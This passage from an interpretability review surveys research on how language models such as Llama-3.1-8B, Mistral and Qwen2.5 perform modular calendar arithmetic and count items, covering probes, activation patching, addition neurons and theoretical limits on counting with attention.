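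In Mistral, they also moved the weekday's representation to points inside and outside the circle, at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The model's top answer then depended on the angle, as expected if the angle identifies the day. The autoencoder's circle worked nearly as well as the fitted probe at layer 8, and better at nearby layers. At layer 6, for example, the probe from layer 8 had no effect, but the autoencoder's circle still changed the answers strongly. The circle is therefore unlikely to be an accident of fitting a probe to seven points.

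These experiments show that the models use the circle to identify the starting month, but not what they do with the month afterwards. Suppose the prompt asks for two months after August, and a researcher moves "August" to October's position on the circle. A model that rotates will turn two steps from October and answer "December". A model with a memorised table will look up October and two, and give the same answer. A model that uses ordinary addition will convert October to 10, add 2 and convert 12 to "December". The experiment changes an input, so every procedure that uses that input gives the same new answer.

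Each month has a different angle on the circle, so a model can convert that angle into a number. An MLP can compute nonlinear functions of the circle's two coordinates. For example, one neuron could become active only near 240 degrees, where August lies, and write the directions that stand for 8. A model could therefore represent months on a circle at the month token and still use base-10 addition at a later position.

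Engels and colleagues base their case for rotation on how the model represents the answer. They found a very clear circle of answers in Mistral's hidden states at layer 25 after subtracting everything that the starting day alone or the offset alone could explain. Before the subtraction, the directions of greatest variation at the answer position showed no obvious circle for the answer. They suggested that the model might use one of two methods known from small transformers: the clock method, which multiplies positions on a circle, or the pizza method, which averages them.

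Their results for individual questions allow a small test of the pizza method. On a single circle, this method should fail when the two inputs are opposite each other, as in "two months after August". If January counts as 1, twelve of the 144 questions have opposite inputs. Mistral got one of them wrong, and Llama 3 8B got none wrong. If January counts as 0, Mistral got two wrong, which is still close to its overall error rate of 13%. These results show no sign of averaging on one circle, but they don't rule out averaging on several circles or multiplying instead.

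The model could also add in the ordinary way and then convert the sum into the circle of answers seen at layer 25. To tell whether it does, researchers need to know what the hidden state contains before the circle appears.

### August and six in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues looked for that intermediate state using the prompts "What month is six months after August?", "What day is three days after Friday?" and a similar one for 24-hour time, with offsets up to twice the length of the cycle. For offsets within one cycle, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. For offsets in the second cycle, such as 13 to 24 months, accuracy fell to about half.

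They then located the inputs with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions whose contents can be swapped between two prompts. At the answer position, the offset arrives around layer 15 and the starting month by layer 18. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping only the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93% of test pairs, and swapping only the offset did so in 97%. For weekdays and hours, the rates were between 94% and 99%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the whole result began to work. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does most of the computation that combines August with six.

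If the model did this by rotating around the month circle, a circle of answers should appear at the same point. Feucht and colleagues found the month circle at the month token in every layer, but they could not reliably find a circle at the answer position until layers 22 to 25.

That gap is suggestive but not conclusive on its own, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the five leading directions. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues also saw no circle of answers in the leading directions, and one appeared only after they removed the information about the inputs. Feucht and colleagues' search could have missed a weak month circle at layer 18 in Llama for the same reason.

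### Moving 14 from one prompt to another

The strongest evidence comes from patching states between calendar questions and plain sums. If the state after layer 18 in a calendar question holds the number 14, it should also work when patched into a plain sum, whereas the angle of February would not.

Feucht and colleagues took the model's state from "What month is six months after August?" and put it into an unrelated sum such as "3+5=". They replaced only the directions that distributed alignment search had linked to the result in either task. In this example the expected output was 14, because August is month 8 and 8+6=14. In more than 60% of cases the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month.

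In Llama, this patch also gave consistently different outputs for questions with the same answer but different ordinary sums, such as August plus six and January plus one. Questions with the answer "March", for example, produced 3 or 15, depending on the sum. Neither rotation nor a table that goes straight from the inputs to the month would produce this difference.

Swapping the month by itself mostly fails after layer 18, so the two inputs are no longer available separately there. This counts against the objection that the patch carried August and six separately and the model's later layers then added them while working on the plain sum.

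A plausible explanation for the extra 100 is that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in these questions, since sums of months never reach 100. A plain sum would then not distinguish 14 from 114.

The reverse patch also worked. When Feucht and colleagues took the result of "6+8=" and put it into a month question, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question had asked, and did not output "14". Accuracy was at least 40% for all three calendar tasks, and for months it about matched the model's normal accuracy on such questions. The model's later layers therefore convert a number into a month even when the number comes from a different kind of prompt.

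The order of the steps is easiest to see with hours, because both the sum and the answer are numbers. When the researchers patched the state from a middle layer into a plain sum, the model gave the full total, such as 28 for eight hours after 20:00. When they patched from a later layer, it gave the reduced hour, which here would be 4.

Patches from month questions that the model had answered wrongly still gave the correct plain sum in 63% of cases. For twenty months after October, for example, the patch could give 30 even though the model had failed to name June. In these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

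### Which circles the model goes around

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B still involves circles, but their periods are those of ordinary numbers. Probes trained on plain sums recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18, and the same probes found circles with these periods in the calendar tasks. Using four of these periods, the August example works as follows, with the month circle added for comparison:

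| Period | August, as 8 | Six | Sum of the angles, where 14 lies | Where 2 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° |
| 12 (not found at layer 18) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |

The numbers 14 and 2 lie at different points on every circle except those of period 2 and 12, so the model still has to work out that both mean February.

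Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, whose groups match these periods, because each one writes mostly into the directions that hold the result of a plain sum. They then applied the same threshold to each calendar task separately and got 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron.

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the hidden state *h* and adds its own vector *d* in proportion to the product:

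$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, *g* depends mainly on one input and *u* on the other. For example, one neuron of period 5 has a large first factor when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and a large second factor when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is large only when both conditions hold, and the sum of the hour and the offset then leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

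The clock method requires a product of this kind, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate one in GPT-J. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons in each group write vectors that together point to the angle of the sum. A neuron that responds to particular pairs of remainders also counts as a rule of thumb, so the two accounts overlap here too. In plain sums, all 28 neurons mix both inputs in both factors, which may be why the two inputs are harder to swap separately in that task.

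Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is even or odd. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side of it (January and March, if the answer is February). The faster circles therefore help the model avoid answers that are off by one.

Switching off all 28 harms the calendar tasks as well as plain sums. The table gives accuracy in per cent for offsets within one cycle. The accuracy of the unchanged model differs slightly from the figures above because these are separate runs:

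| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in that MLP | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 86 | 24 | 0.5 |

The second column is good evidence that the other neurons in layer 18 matter little. The third shows that the model has other ways to answer besides using the 28 neurons. Without them, it still got half of the hour questions and more than a third of the month questions right, far more than it would by guessing. Other layers may add small offsets on their own, or the model may have memorised common cases. Either would fit the patching results.

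### Weak points in the case for ordinary addition

Steering supports the account on average but is less reliable for single questions. Feucht and colleagues used the probes trained on plain sums to set the sum in month questions to each value from 1 to 12. Averaged over all prompts, the model shifted towards the intended month. But even at ten times the normal radius, steering worked well for most targets on "seven months after January" and had hardly any effect on "three months after January". No target was above 12, so the experiment didn't test whether setting the sum to 14 would give February.

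The claim that the model passes through a definite ordinary sum is much better supported for months and hours than for weekdays. With Monday as 1, three days after Friday should give 5 + 3 = 8, but the patches into plain sums consistently gave results 4 too high, so this question would give 12. Feucht and colleagues therefore numbered Monday as 5 for the patches. For steering, numbering Saturday as 0 worked best, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they can't explain either choice. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results makes a good fit easier to get, and two numberings for the same days are hard to reconcile. The ablations still show that the neurons matter for weekdays.

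Feucht and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. On a circle, four months after November is no harder to find than four months after January, so this difference suggests that the model treats January as a starting point.

Questions that pass December also tend to have larger offsets, which weakens this argument. Among offsets from 1 to 12, the average is 4.3 for questions that stay within the year and 8.3 for those that pass December. The difference in accuracy also depends on the model or the prompt. In Engels and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the same model, got 77 of the 78 questions that pass December right. Mistral got 17% of these wrong, compared with 9% of the others.

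Accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy for offsets of up to twelve months was 19%, compared with 81% for their standard question. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on the birth question to 13%. A model could use the same addition mechanism for both questions and still fail more often on one because the month or the offset doesn't reach the answer position in a usable form.

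### Other models and other sequences

The detailed evidence for ordinary addition comes from one model, Llama, while Engels and colleagues' suggestion of a clock or pizza algorithm concerns mainly Mistral 7B, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Their observations also fit together fairly well. Both found a circle at the month or weekday token, an answer that forms at the last position in the second half of the layers, and a circle of answers around layer 25. The missing test is to patch Mistral's state from a month question into a plain sum before that circle of answers appears. If patching in August plus six gives 14, Mistral probably adds in the same way as Llama. If August plus six and January plus one give the same result, rotation becomes more likely.

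The late circle of answers also affects Llama-3.1-8B's output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), who include several of Feucht's co-authors, studied layer 28 of 32. They averaged the hidden states for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth loop through the averages. When they moved the hidden state along the loop from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

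By layer 28 the model has already added the inputs, so these edits change how it expresses the answer, not how it calculates it. The loop may just reflect which answers the model treats as close alternatives. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model's output probabilities also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to the neighboring days.

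They also asked for letters, as in "What letter comes four letters after M?", and for ages, as in "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" For both, the averaged hidden states and the output probabilities lay along open curves instead of loops. This fits how people usually treat the alphabet, as a sequence with a first and a last letter. The hidden-state curve describes the answers at a late layer, so it can't show whether the model gets from M to Q by adding 13 and 4. A patch into a plain sum could test this, since the sum should come out as 17 if the model treats letters as numbers.

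Feucht and colleagues did not study other cycles, such as the twelve notes of the musical scale, and they tested only forward steps. A question such as "What month is four months before July?" would require subtraction, and "How many months are there from July to September?" would require finding the offset between two given months. The 28 neurons might help with either, but the results on forward questions don't show whether they do.

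How the model converts 14 to February also remains unexplained. The conversion happens somewhere after layer 18, fails more often as the sum grows, and works far better for months than for an explicit request to reduce a number modulo 12. The model could subtract 12 and then name the second month, or it could have learned separately that 2, 14 and 26 all lead to "February". Separate learning would fit the drop in accuracy for larger sums, which the model has probably seen less often with months. Researchers could test this by patching from the layers between the sum and the month name into a plain sum. If the model subtracts first, the patch should give 2 instead of 14, as it does for hours.

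## In what ways can a transformer count at all?

To count the apples in a list without chain of thought, a model has to produce a number from the repeated items themselves, using a fixed number of attention heads and MLPs, whereas a calendar question already states the numbers to combine. Researchers have found several ways to count by choosing the weights by hand. They have also studied whether training small transformers produces the same weights.

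### Why averaging is not enough

An attention head's weights add up to one, so its output is an average, not a sum. Suppose a head at the end of a list attends only to the word "apple", and every "apple" has the value vector *v*. With three apples the head outputs *v*/3 + *v*/3 + *v*/3 = *v*, and with thirty it also outputs *v*.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about whole texts. Repeating a list doubles every item's count but leaves its share of the list unchanged, so an attention layer without position information gives the same output for the original and the doubled list. The layer can compute that a third of the items are apples, but not how many apples there are. To recover the number, the model needs something to compare that fraction with, such as a token that occurs exactly once.

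### The weight left on a start token

Many models put a special start token before every text, and this token can serve as the reference. A head and an MLP can then count apples as follows:

1. At the current "apple", the head's query matches the start token and every "apple" equally well, and matches other words poorly.
2. The softmax divides the weight equally among the *n* apples and the start token, so each gets 1/(*n* + 1).
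3. The start token's value vector has a 1 in a direction where all other tokens have a 0, so the head writes 1/(*n* + 1) in that direction.
4. The MLP converts 1/(*n* + 1) into *n*.

The weakness of this method is precision. One more apple lowers the start token's weight by

$$\frac{1}{n+1}-\frac{1}{n+2}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

| Apples | Weight on the start token | Drop caused by one more apple |
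|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If the model stores the weight in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some neighbouring counts give the same rounded weight from about 180 apples onward.

Other words also interfere, because a softmax never gives them exactly zero weight. Suppose a text has 10 apples and 990 other words, and an apple's match score is higher by 5. Each other word then gets 0.7% of an apple's weight, but together they raise the apparent count to nearly 17 apples. Keeping this error below half an apple requires a score difference of at least 7.6, and the required difference grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

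The MLP's task also gets harder. Yehudai and colleagues analyse a close variant in which the current token's own weight serves as the reference. They prove that an MLP with ReLU neurons needs a width proportional to the length of the text to turn these weights back into exact counts. The MLP needs this width because each neuron can add only one bend to its output, while the curve of 1/*x* keeps getting steeper near zero.

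A model can count without matching if a head attends equally to every token. In a text of 12 tokens, including the start token and three apples, the start token contributes 1/12 and the apples contribute 3/12. Dividing the second number by the first gives 3, the number of apples. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses this pair of numbers in a construction for parity. Layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, can enlarge both numbers without changing their ratio.

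Language models get worse at direct counting as the number of items grows, which is consistent with a shrinking gap between neighbouring counts. But Ait Hou and colleagues found that different models make different kinds of errors on the same lists, which would not be expected if a single limit on attention caused them all.

### Comparing tokens inside the MLP

The head doesn't have to pick out the apples itself. Suppose that every word in the vocabulary has its own direction *e*, at right angles to all the others, and that the head simply averages the whole list. For "apple pear apple apple fig", the hidden state at an "apple" is then the word's own vector plus the average:

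$$h = e_{\text{apple}} + \tfrac{1}{5}\left(3e_{\text{apple}} + e_{\text{pear}} + e_{\text{fig}}\right)$$

The average is a histogram of the list, and the MLP has to select the entry for the current word. It can do this with one neuron per word. Each neuron measures the hidden state along its word's direction, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. The neuron for "apple" gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. The neuron for "pear" gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which is set to zero. Multiplying 0.6 by the list's length, 5, gives 3 apples, so the model also needs the length.

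Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, call this inventory-based counting, because the MLP stores the whole vocabulary. They call it relation-based counting when attention compares the tokens, as it does with the start token. Relation-based counting can work with a single MLP neuron if the output layer maps that neuron's value to a count. Inventory-based counting needs as many neurons as there are tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens but only 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so it could not keep a full inventory of this kind in one layer.

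### Vocabulary and vector size

At most *d* vectors of *d* numbers can all be at right angles to each other, so if the vocabulary has more than *d* words, some of their vectors must overlap. For example, if the vectors for "pear" and "apple" overlap by 0.1, twenty pears add two to the count of apples. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when the vocabulary is at least twice as large as *d*, the histogram method's error on some lists grows at least in proportion to the square root of the list's length.

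A model can count with fewer dimensions than there are tokens in its vocabulary, because counts are whole numbers and an error smaller than half an item disappears when the result is rounded. Behrens and colleagues hand-built a one-layer network without softmax that counts perfectly in lists of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, using vectors of 12 numbers. With softmax, attention can reduce the weight of similar but different tokens almost to zero, so the vector size only has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

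Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit that covers any number of layers. Take a transformer with *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and a vocabulary of *m*. Suppose that its embeddings are no longer than *R*, and let *K*₁ and *K*₂ limit how much its value matrices and MLPs can magnify a difference between two inputs. On some list of *N* + 1 tokens, its error is then at least

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(HK_1K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

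The proof uses the two words with the most similar embeddings. One list contains the first word *N* + 1 times. The other contains the second word *N* times, followed by the first word once. The correct counts for the final word are *N* + 1 and 1, but the network's outputs for the two lists can differ only as much as the network can magnify the small difference between the embeddings.

This bound is weak for networks of realistic size. The quantity *m*^(1/*d*) is close to 1 when *d* is large, but for a fixed *d* it moves away from 1 as the vocabulary grows, not toward 1 as Yehudai and colleagues write. For GPT-2 small, with vectors of 768 numbers, it is about 1.014, so the subtracted term is about 70 times (*HK*₁*K*₂)^*L* *R*. For a list of 100 words, the bound then rules out exact counting only if that product is below about 0.7, and a trained network with 12 layers almost certainly exceeds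 this. The theorem shows that a network with small weights can't count over a huge vocabulary, but it doesn't show that an ordinary language model can't count a short list.

Finding the count of the most common word is harder, because the model has to keep track of every word at once. Suppose the first half of a list contains one set of objects and the second half another, with no repeats within either half. The highest count is 2 if the sets share an object and 1 if they don't. A single attention layer has to carry enough information about the first half to determine which is true. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the product of the layer's vector size, number of heads and bits of precision must grow in proportion to the vocabulary size or the list length, whichever is smaller. Their argument does not extend to deeper networks, which can spread the information over many positions.

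### Odd or even

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A person can find it by switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1, without knowing the total. Parity is hard for a transformer because changing any single bit changes the answer.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest match score, can compute parity for strings of every length. Setting a small share of the bits, say 10%, to suitable values can make them attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a fixed number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the correct answer but not the output. The proof holds for weights of any size and numbers of any precision,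 but it requires a fixed number of layers and heads.

Ordinary soft attention spreads its weight, so every bit can have some effect. Chiang and Cholak describe Hahn's result for this case: changing one bit changes the output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the string's length. This rules out confident answers on long strings, not correct ones. They demonstrate this with a two-layer transformer that they built by hand, which uses a position in place of the count:

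1. In the first layer, a head averages over the whole string and finds *k*/*n* and 1/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s and *n* includes one special token at position 0.
2. The MLP at each position *i* compares *k*/*n* with *i*/*n* and marks the position where they are equal.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

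For 10110, *k* is 3, so the network marks position 3. Since 3 is odd, the number of 1s is odd. The network gave the correct answer for every string that Chiang and Cholak tried, with lengths up to 1,000. But at *n* = 100, with one natural choice of weights, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.50004. Layer normalisation can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1 if it omits the small constant that practical implementations add for stability.

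A transformer can count modulo a number in few layers because it can add up all the 1s at once and then take the remainder. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses this shortcut to compute parity in one layer, where attention produces the sums and the MLP reduces them modulo 2. The shortcut reduces depth but doesn't necessarily reduce width, because the MLP's output has to flip each time the count increases by one. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the number of neurons therefore has to grow with the length of the longest string.

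The same work extends the idea to a large class of step-by-step machines, which it breaks down into modular counters and simple memory units. The number of layers then depends on how many states the machine has, not on the length of the text. According to Yehudai and colleagues, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) showed that transformers can express complex conditions on token counts. None of these results implies that training will produce the necessary weights. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that solves parity, but they report that transformers fail to learn it in practice.

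### Which method small models learn

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to output, for each position in a list, how many times that position's token occurs in the list. The lists had 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. The models had no position information and no causal mask, and their vector size and number of MLP neurons each ranged from 1 to 128.

Models with a start token came close to 100% accuracy with a single MLP neuron once the vectors had more than 32 numbers. Models with a softmax but no start token needed vectors of that size and at least 32 neurons, one for each token in the vocabulary. The constructions predict this. Without a start token as a reference, any signal that all tokens share has a total weight of one in every list, so the MLP has to do the comparison. When Behrens and colleagues removed the softmax, the weights no longer had to add up to one, and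 a single neuron was enough even without a start token.

In one of the best models with a start token, the attention weight on the start token varied with how often the current token occurred, and changing the start token's share in an artificial hidden state changed the predicted count. However, this model attended more to other tokens than to copies of the current one, the reverse of the construction above. In a list of fixed length, more copies of a token leave fewer other tokens to take up attention, so the start token's weight should rise with the count. This method would probably fail on lists of other lengths.

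Behrens and colleagues could build a perfect network by hand with vectors of only four numbers, but none of their trained models learned one. They suspect that such a network is hard to learn because it needs extreme numerical precision.

Yehudai and colleagues trained models on larger vocabularies, of 16 to 512 tokens, with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. Error rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, and more slowly for larger vectors, although they describe a sharp change where the vocabulary becomes larger than the vector. Extra layers and heads delayed the rise but did not prevent it. These experiments support the idea that crowded embeddings make counting harder to learn, but they do not support a strict threshold.

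### Learning the wrong reference

A model can count perfectly on its training data while relying on something that only happens to stay constant there. *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) gives clear examples. Its models took a string of 512 tokens, made up of 0s, 1s and four pairs of square brackets, and reported how many 1s each pair enclosed. One layer processed the string and another produced the four answers. The best models were almost always exactly right.

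The best model first computes which region each 1 is in. In the first layer, each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If it attended to them equally, all of them would be opening brackets in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third, 4/7 in the fourth, and 1/2 between regions. This method works only with a causal mask, and models without one did very badly.

In the second layer, the model attends to the 1s in the right region and to the start token. With *n* such 1s, its probabilities for the possible counts are close to

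$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(n\,a_1 v_1 + a_{\text{start}}v_{\text{start}}\big)$$

where *a* is the attention weight on a token and *v* is the list of scores that the token contributes to the possible counts. The 1s raise the scores of larger counts and the start token raises those of smaller ones, so the total peaks near *n*. The peak gets wider as *n* grows, which means that the model becomes less certain about large counts.

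Other models used different tokens in place of the start token. One used the closing brackets, of which there were always four in training, and failed when Golkar and colleagues gave it three regions. Another used the 0s, which made up about half of every string, and failed when the strings were only 300 tokens long. Each did well on the test that the other failed. Accuracy on strings like those in training could not distinguish these models from the one that used the start token.

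### Counting past the training range

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) examines whether a transformer that has learned to count to 50 can continue to 100. Chang and Bisk trained models with one, two or four layers to write the running total at each token, then tested them on totals from 51 to 100. Accuracy beyond 50 was zero, even when the models had also learned to recite the numbers up to 100.

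They then gave each sequence a starting number, such as 10, so that the right outputs were 11, 12, 13 and so on. The models now practised every number up to 100 without ever seeing more than 50 items. Two further tasks were to count modulo 10 and to count each of ten kinds of token separately. The table shows the accuracy of four-layer models, in per cent, on sequences longer than those in training:

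| Position information | Starting number | Modulo 10 | Each kind separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 12 | 100 |
| Fixed sine waves | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| Learned vector per position | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Rotation of queries and keys | 99 | 12 | 53 |
| One number per position | 84 | 12 | 98 |

These are the best results from five training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The last column tests longer sequences but not higher counts, since no kind of token occurred more than ten times in training or testing.

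No method of representing position did well on all three tasks. Models with no position information failed in the modulo 10 column because the sequences repeated one token and had no start token. Every head averaged identical vectors, so the hidden states were the same at every position and held no information about the count. Rotating the queries and keys doesn't help, because it changes the attention weights but not the values, and the average of identical values is the same under any weights.

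The models that did well on this task seem to have used positions instead of counting tokens. Chang and Bisk numbered the positions from a random starting point, so the model had to find the first token's position and subtract it from the current one, modulo 10. If the first token is at position 37 and the current one is at 52, the difference is 15, so the current token is the sixteenth and the answer is 6. The models' hidden states formed clusters according to the last digit of the position, as this method requires. The method would not work for a list in which only some of the tokens should be counted.

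The 99% in the starting-number column is also fragile, because the same kind of model failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Chang and Bisk know of no general method that it could have learned. By contrast, a single-layer LSTM, which updates a stored state at every token, reached perfect accuracy on longer sequences in all these tasks.

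## Do language models keep a running count of the items in a list?

In short lists of repeated words, language models keep a running count at each item, and changing that count can change the answer. The evidence for a running count is strongest when the items are identical and the question comes before the list. When a model counts facts scattered through a long text, the count at each fact is imprecise. If the model answers directly, it seems to rely on information that it gathers at the end from all the facts.

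### Reading a number from one item

Hasani and colleagues studied lists of one to nine fruits in Qwen2.5 7B and in a Llama 3 model of similar size. The logit lens was too noisy to be useful for numbers, so they built CountScope, which works by activation patching:

1. The model reads a list such as "apple, apple, apple, apple, apple", and the researchers save the hidden states at one item, say the fourth.
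2. They write a second prompt, which contains a placeholder item and a question about how many items there are.
3. While the model processes the second prompt, they replace the placeholder's hidden states with the saved ones.
4. They record the probability of each number as the answer.

If the second prompt contains only one item, the model would normally answer 1. If it answers 4 instead, the saved states must contain something the model uses as a count of four. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the model's own layers, rather than a separately trained readout, turn the states into an answer.

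The table gives the average probability of the right number in Qwen2.5 when the question comes before the list. For a comma, the right number is the next item's number.

| States copied from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item in a list of identical words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Item in a list of different words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
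| Comma before the item, identical words | – | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Comma before the item, different words | – | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

When the items in a list are identical, each item's number can be read from it almost perfectly. When the items are different words, this pattern breaks down after the fifth item, although Hasani and colleagues describe it as only slightly weaker. The most likely reading for the sixth through ninth items is still 5. Yet Qwen2.5 correctly answered every question about the total number of items in such lists, so it must get the total from somewhere other than the last item, likely the comma before it.

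These numbers could still be positions instead of counts, since the items are evenly spaced. The best evidence against this comes from lists that group the fruits by kind, such as two apples, three oranges and four peaches. CountScope usually read the count within the group, so it read 3 at the last orange, instead of the 5 expected from that word's position in the list.

The same experiment shows that the running count can restart after an interruption. If the list has two apples, then three oranges, then four more apples, the count at the last apple is 4, not 6. After a shorter interruption, such as a single orange, the count continues from where it was. A model therefore can't always get the total number of apples by copying the count at the last one. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 still gave the right total for one kind of fruit in 88% to 94% of lists with repeated kinds.

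Hasani and colleagues also tried CountScope on short passages that repeat a word in sentences such as "Confirm: apple." The right number had an average probability of 0.81, and each wrong number had 0.02. This shows that the effect is not limited to comma-separated lists, but the sentences were short and regular, so position still predicted the count well.

### Does the answer use these numbers?

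Hasani and colleagues placed the question after the list and set the hidden states of the whole list to zero, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.73 on average. Zeroing the question's hidden states instead lowered it by only 0.03. When they zeroed one item at a time, zeroing the last item lowered the probability most, by 0.95 on average.

The size of that drop does not show that the last item stores the total. If a model instead added up separate records of the items at the answer position, losing any one of nine could change its answer from 9 to 8, and the probability of 9 would fall just as much. The comparison between items is better evidence, because the last item should matter no more than the others if the model adds up separate records. A hidden state of zero is also unnatural, which may be why zeroing one item did more damage than zeroing the whole list.

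Copying states between lists gives a sharper test. In the "continued counting" experiment, Hasani and colleagues took the last *k* items of a source list and copied their hidden states over the first *k* items of a target list. If each item adds one to the number before it, the count should carry on from the end of the source list, and the answer should be

$$N_{\mathrm{source}} + N_{\mathrm{target}} - k$$

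For example, suppose researchers copy the model's activations for the last two items of a six-item list over those for the first two items of a five-item list. If the model keeps a running count, it should then count the three remaining items as 7, 8 and 9 and answer 9, even though the prompt still contains five items.

In a related experiment, they copied the last *k* items of the source over the last *k* items of the target. If the model simply read the last item, it would always give the source's count. The results instead fit the largest number left anywhere in the list:

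$$\max(N_{\mathrm{source}},\ N_{\mathrm{target}} - k)$$

Replacing the state at the last item of a five-item list with one from an eight-item list makes the model predict 8. If the replacement comes from a three-item list, the model predicts 4, the count at the fourth item of the original list.

The table shows the average probability of the predicted answer, in per cent:

| Experiment | Items copied | Qwen2.5, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question first | Llama 3, question last |
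|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued counting | 1 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Continued counting | 2 | 82 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Largest number | 1 | 59 | 13 | 28 | 15 |
| Largest number | 2 | 91 | 31 | 66 | 34 |

When the question comes before the list and two items are copied, both models usually behave as they would if they kept a running count. Few other counting experiments change the answer to a particular number so reliably.

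An item's number probably depends on several earlier tokens. Hasani and colleagues conclude instead that the counter is memoryless, meaning that each item's number depends only on the most recent one. If that were so, copying one item should work as well as copying two, but the first row shows that copying one almost never gave the predicted answer. Copying two words without the comma between them lowered the probability in Qwen2.5 from 82% to 58%.

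The effect also mostly disappears when the question comes last. Qwen2.5 counted lists of identical items correctly about 92% of the time whether the question came before or after the list, so it can count well even when copied items rarely continue the count. When the question comes last, the items' states can't depend on it, and the model may do more of the counting at later positions.

### Commas as a cue

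A list of *n* items has *n* − 1 commas, so a model can get the right total by counting commas. To test how much the answer depends on the commas, Hasani and colleagues copied the first comma's hidden states over those of every later comma and left the words unchanged. The probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 on average for lists of identical words and by 0.97 for lists of different words. For identical words, the drop was 0.26 with three items but close to 1 with six or more.

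When the question came after the list, Qwen2.5 counted identical words with 97% accuracy even without commas, slightly better than with normal commas. When some commas were doubled, its accuracy fell to 8%. So Qwen2.5 doesn't need commas to count identical words, but they affect its count when they are present. Llama 3 relies on commas more, and its accuracy without them was 19%. For lists of different words without commas, accuracy was 75% for Qwen2.5 and 31% for Llama 3.

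The running number is therefore partly a count of separators. This would be a useful thing to learn from ordinary text, where a comma usually marks off one item, whatever its wording. But a model that counts this way hasn't identified the items the question is about, and it will miscount when the punctuation is irregular.

### Why larger numbers need more layers

Hasani and colleagues repeated CountScope on a list of nine items to find out where in the network the numbers form. This time they copied an item's states only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the states in later layers. Copying up to about layer 5 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers was enough to read small numbers, but reading 9 required copying up to about layer 16.

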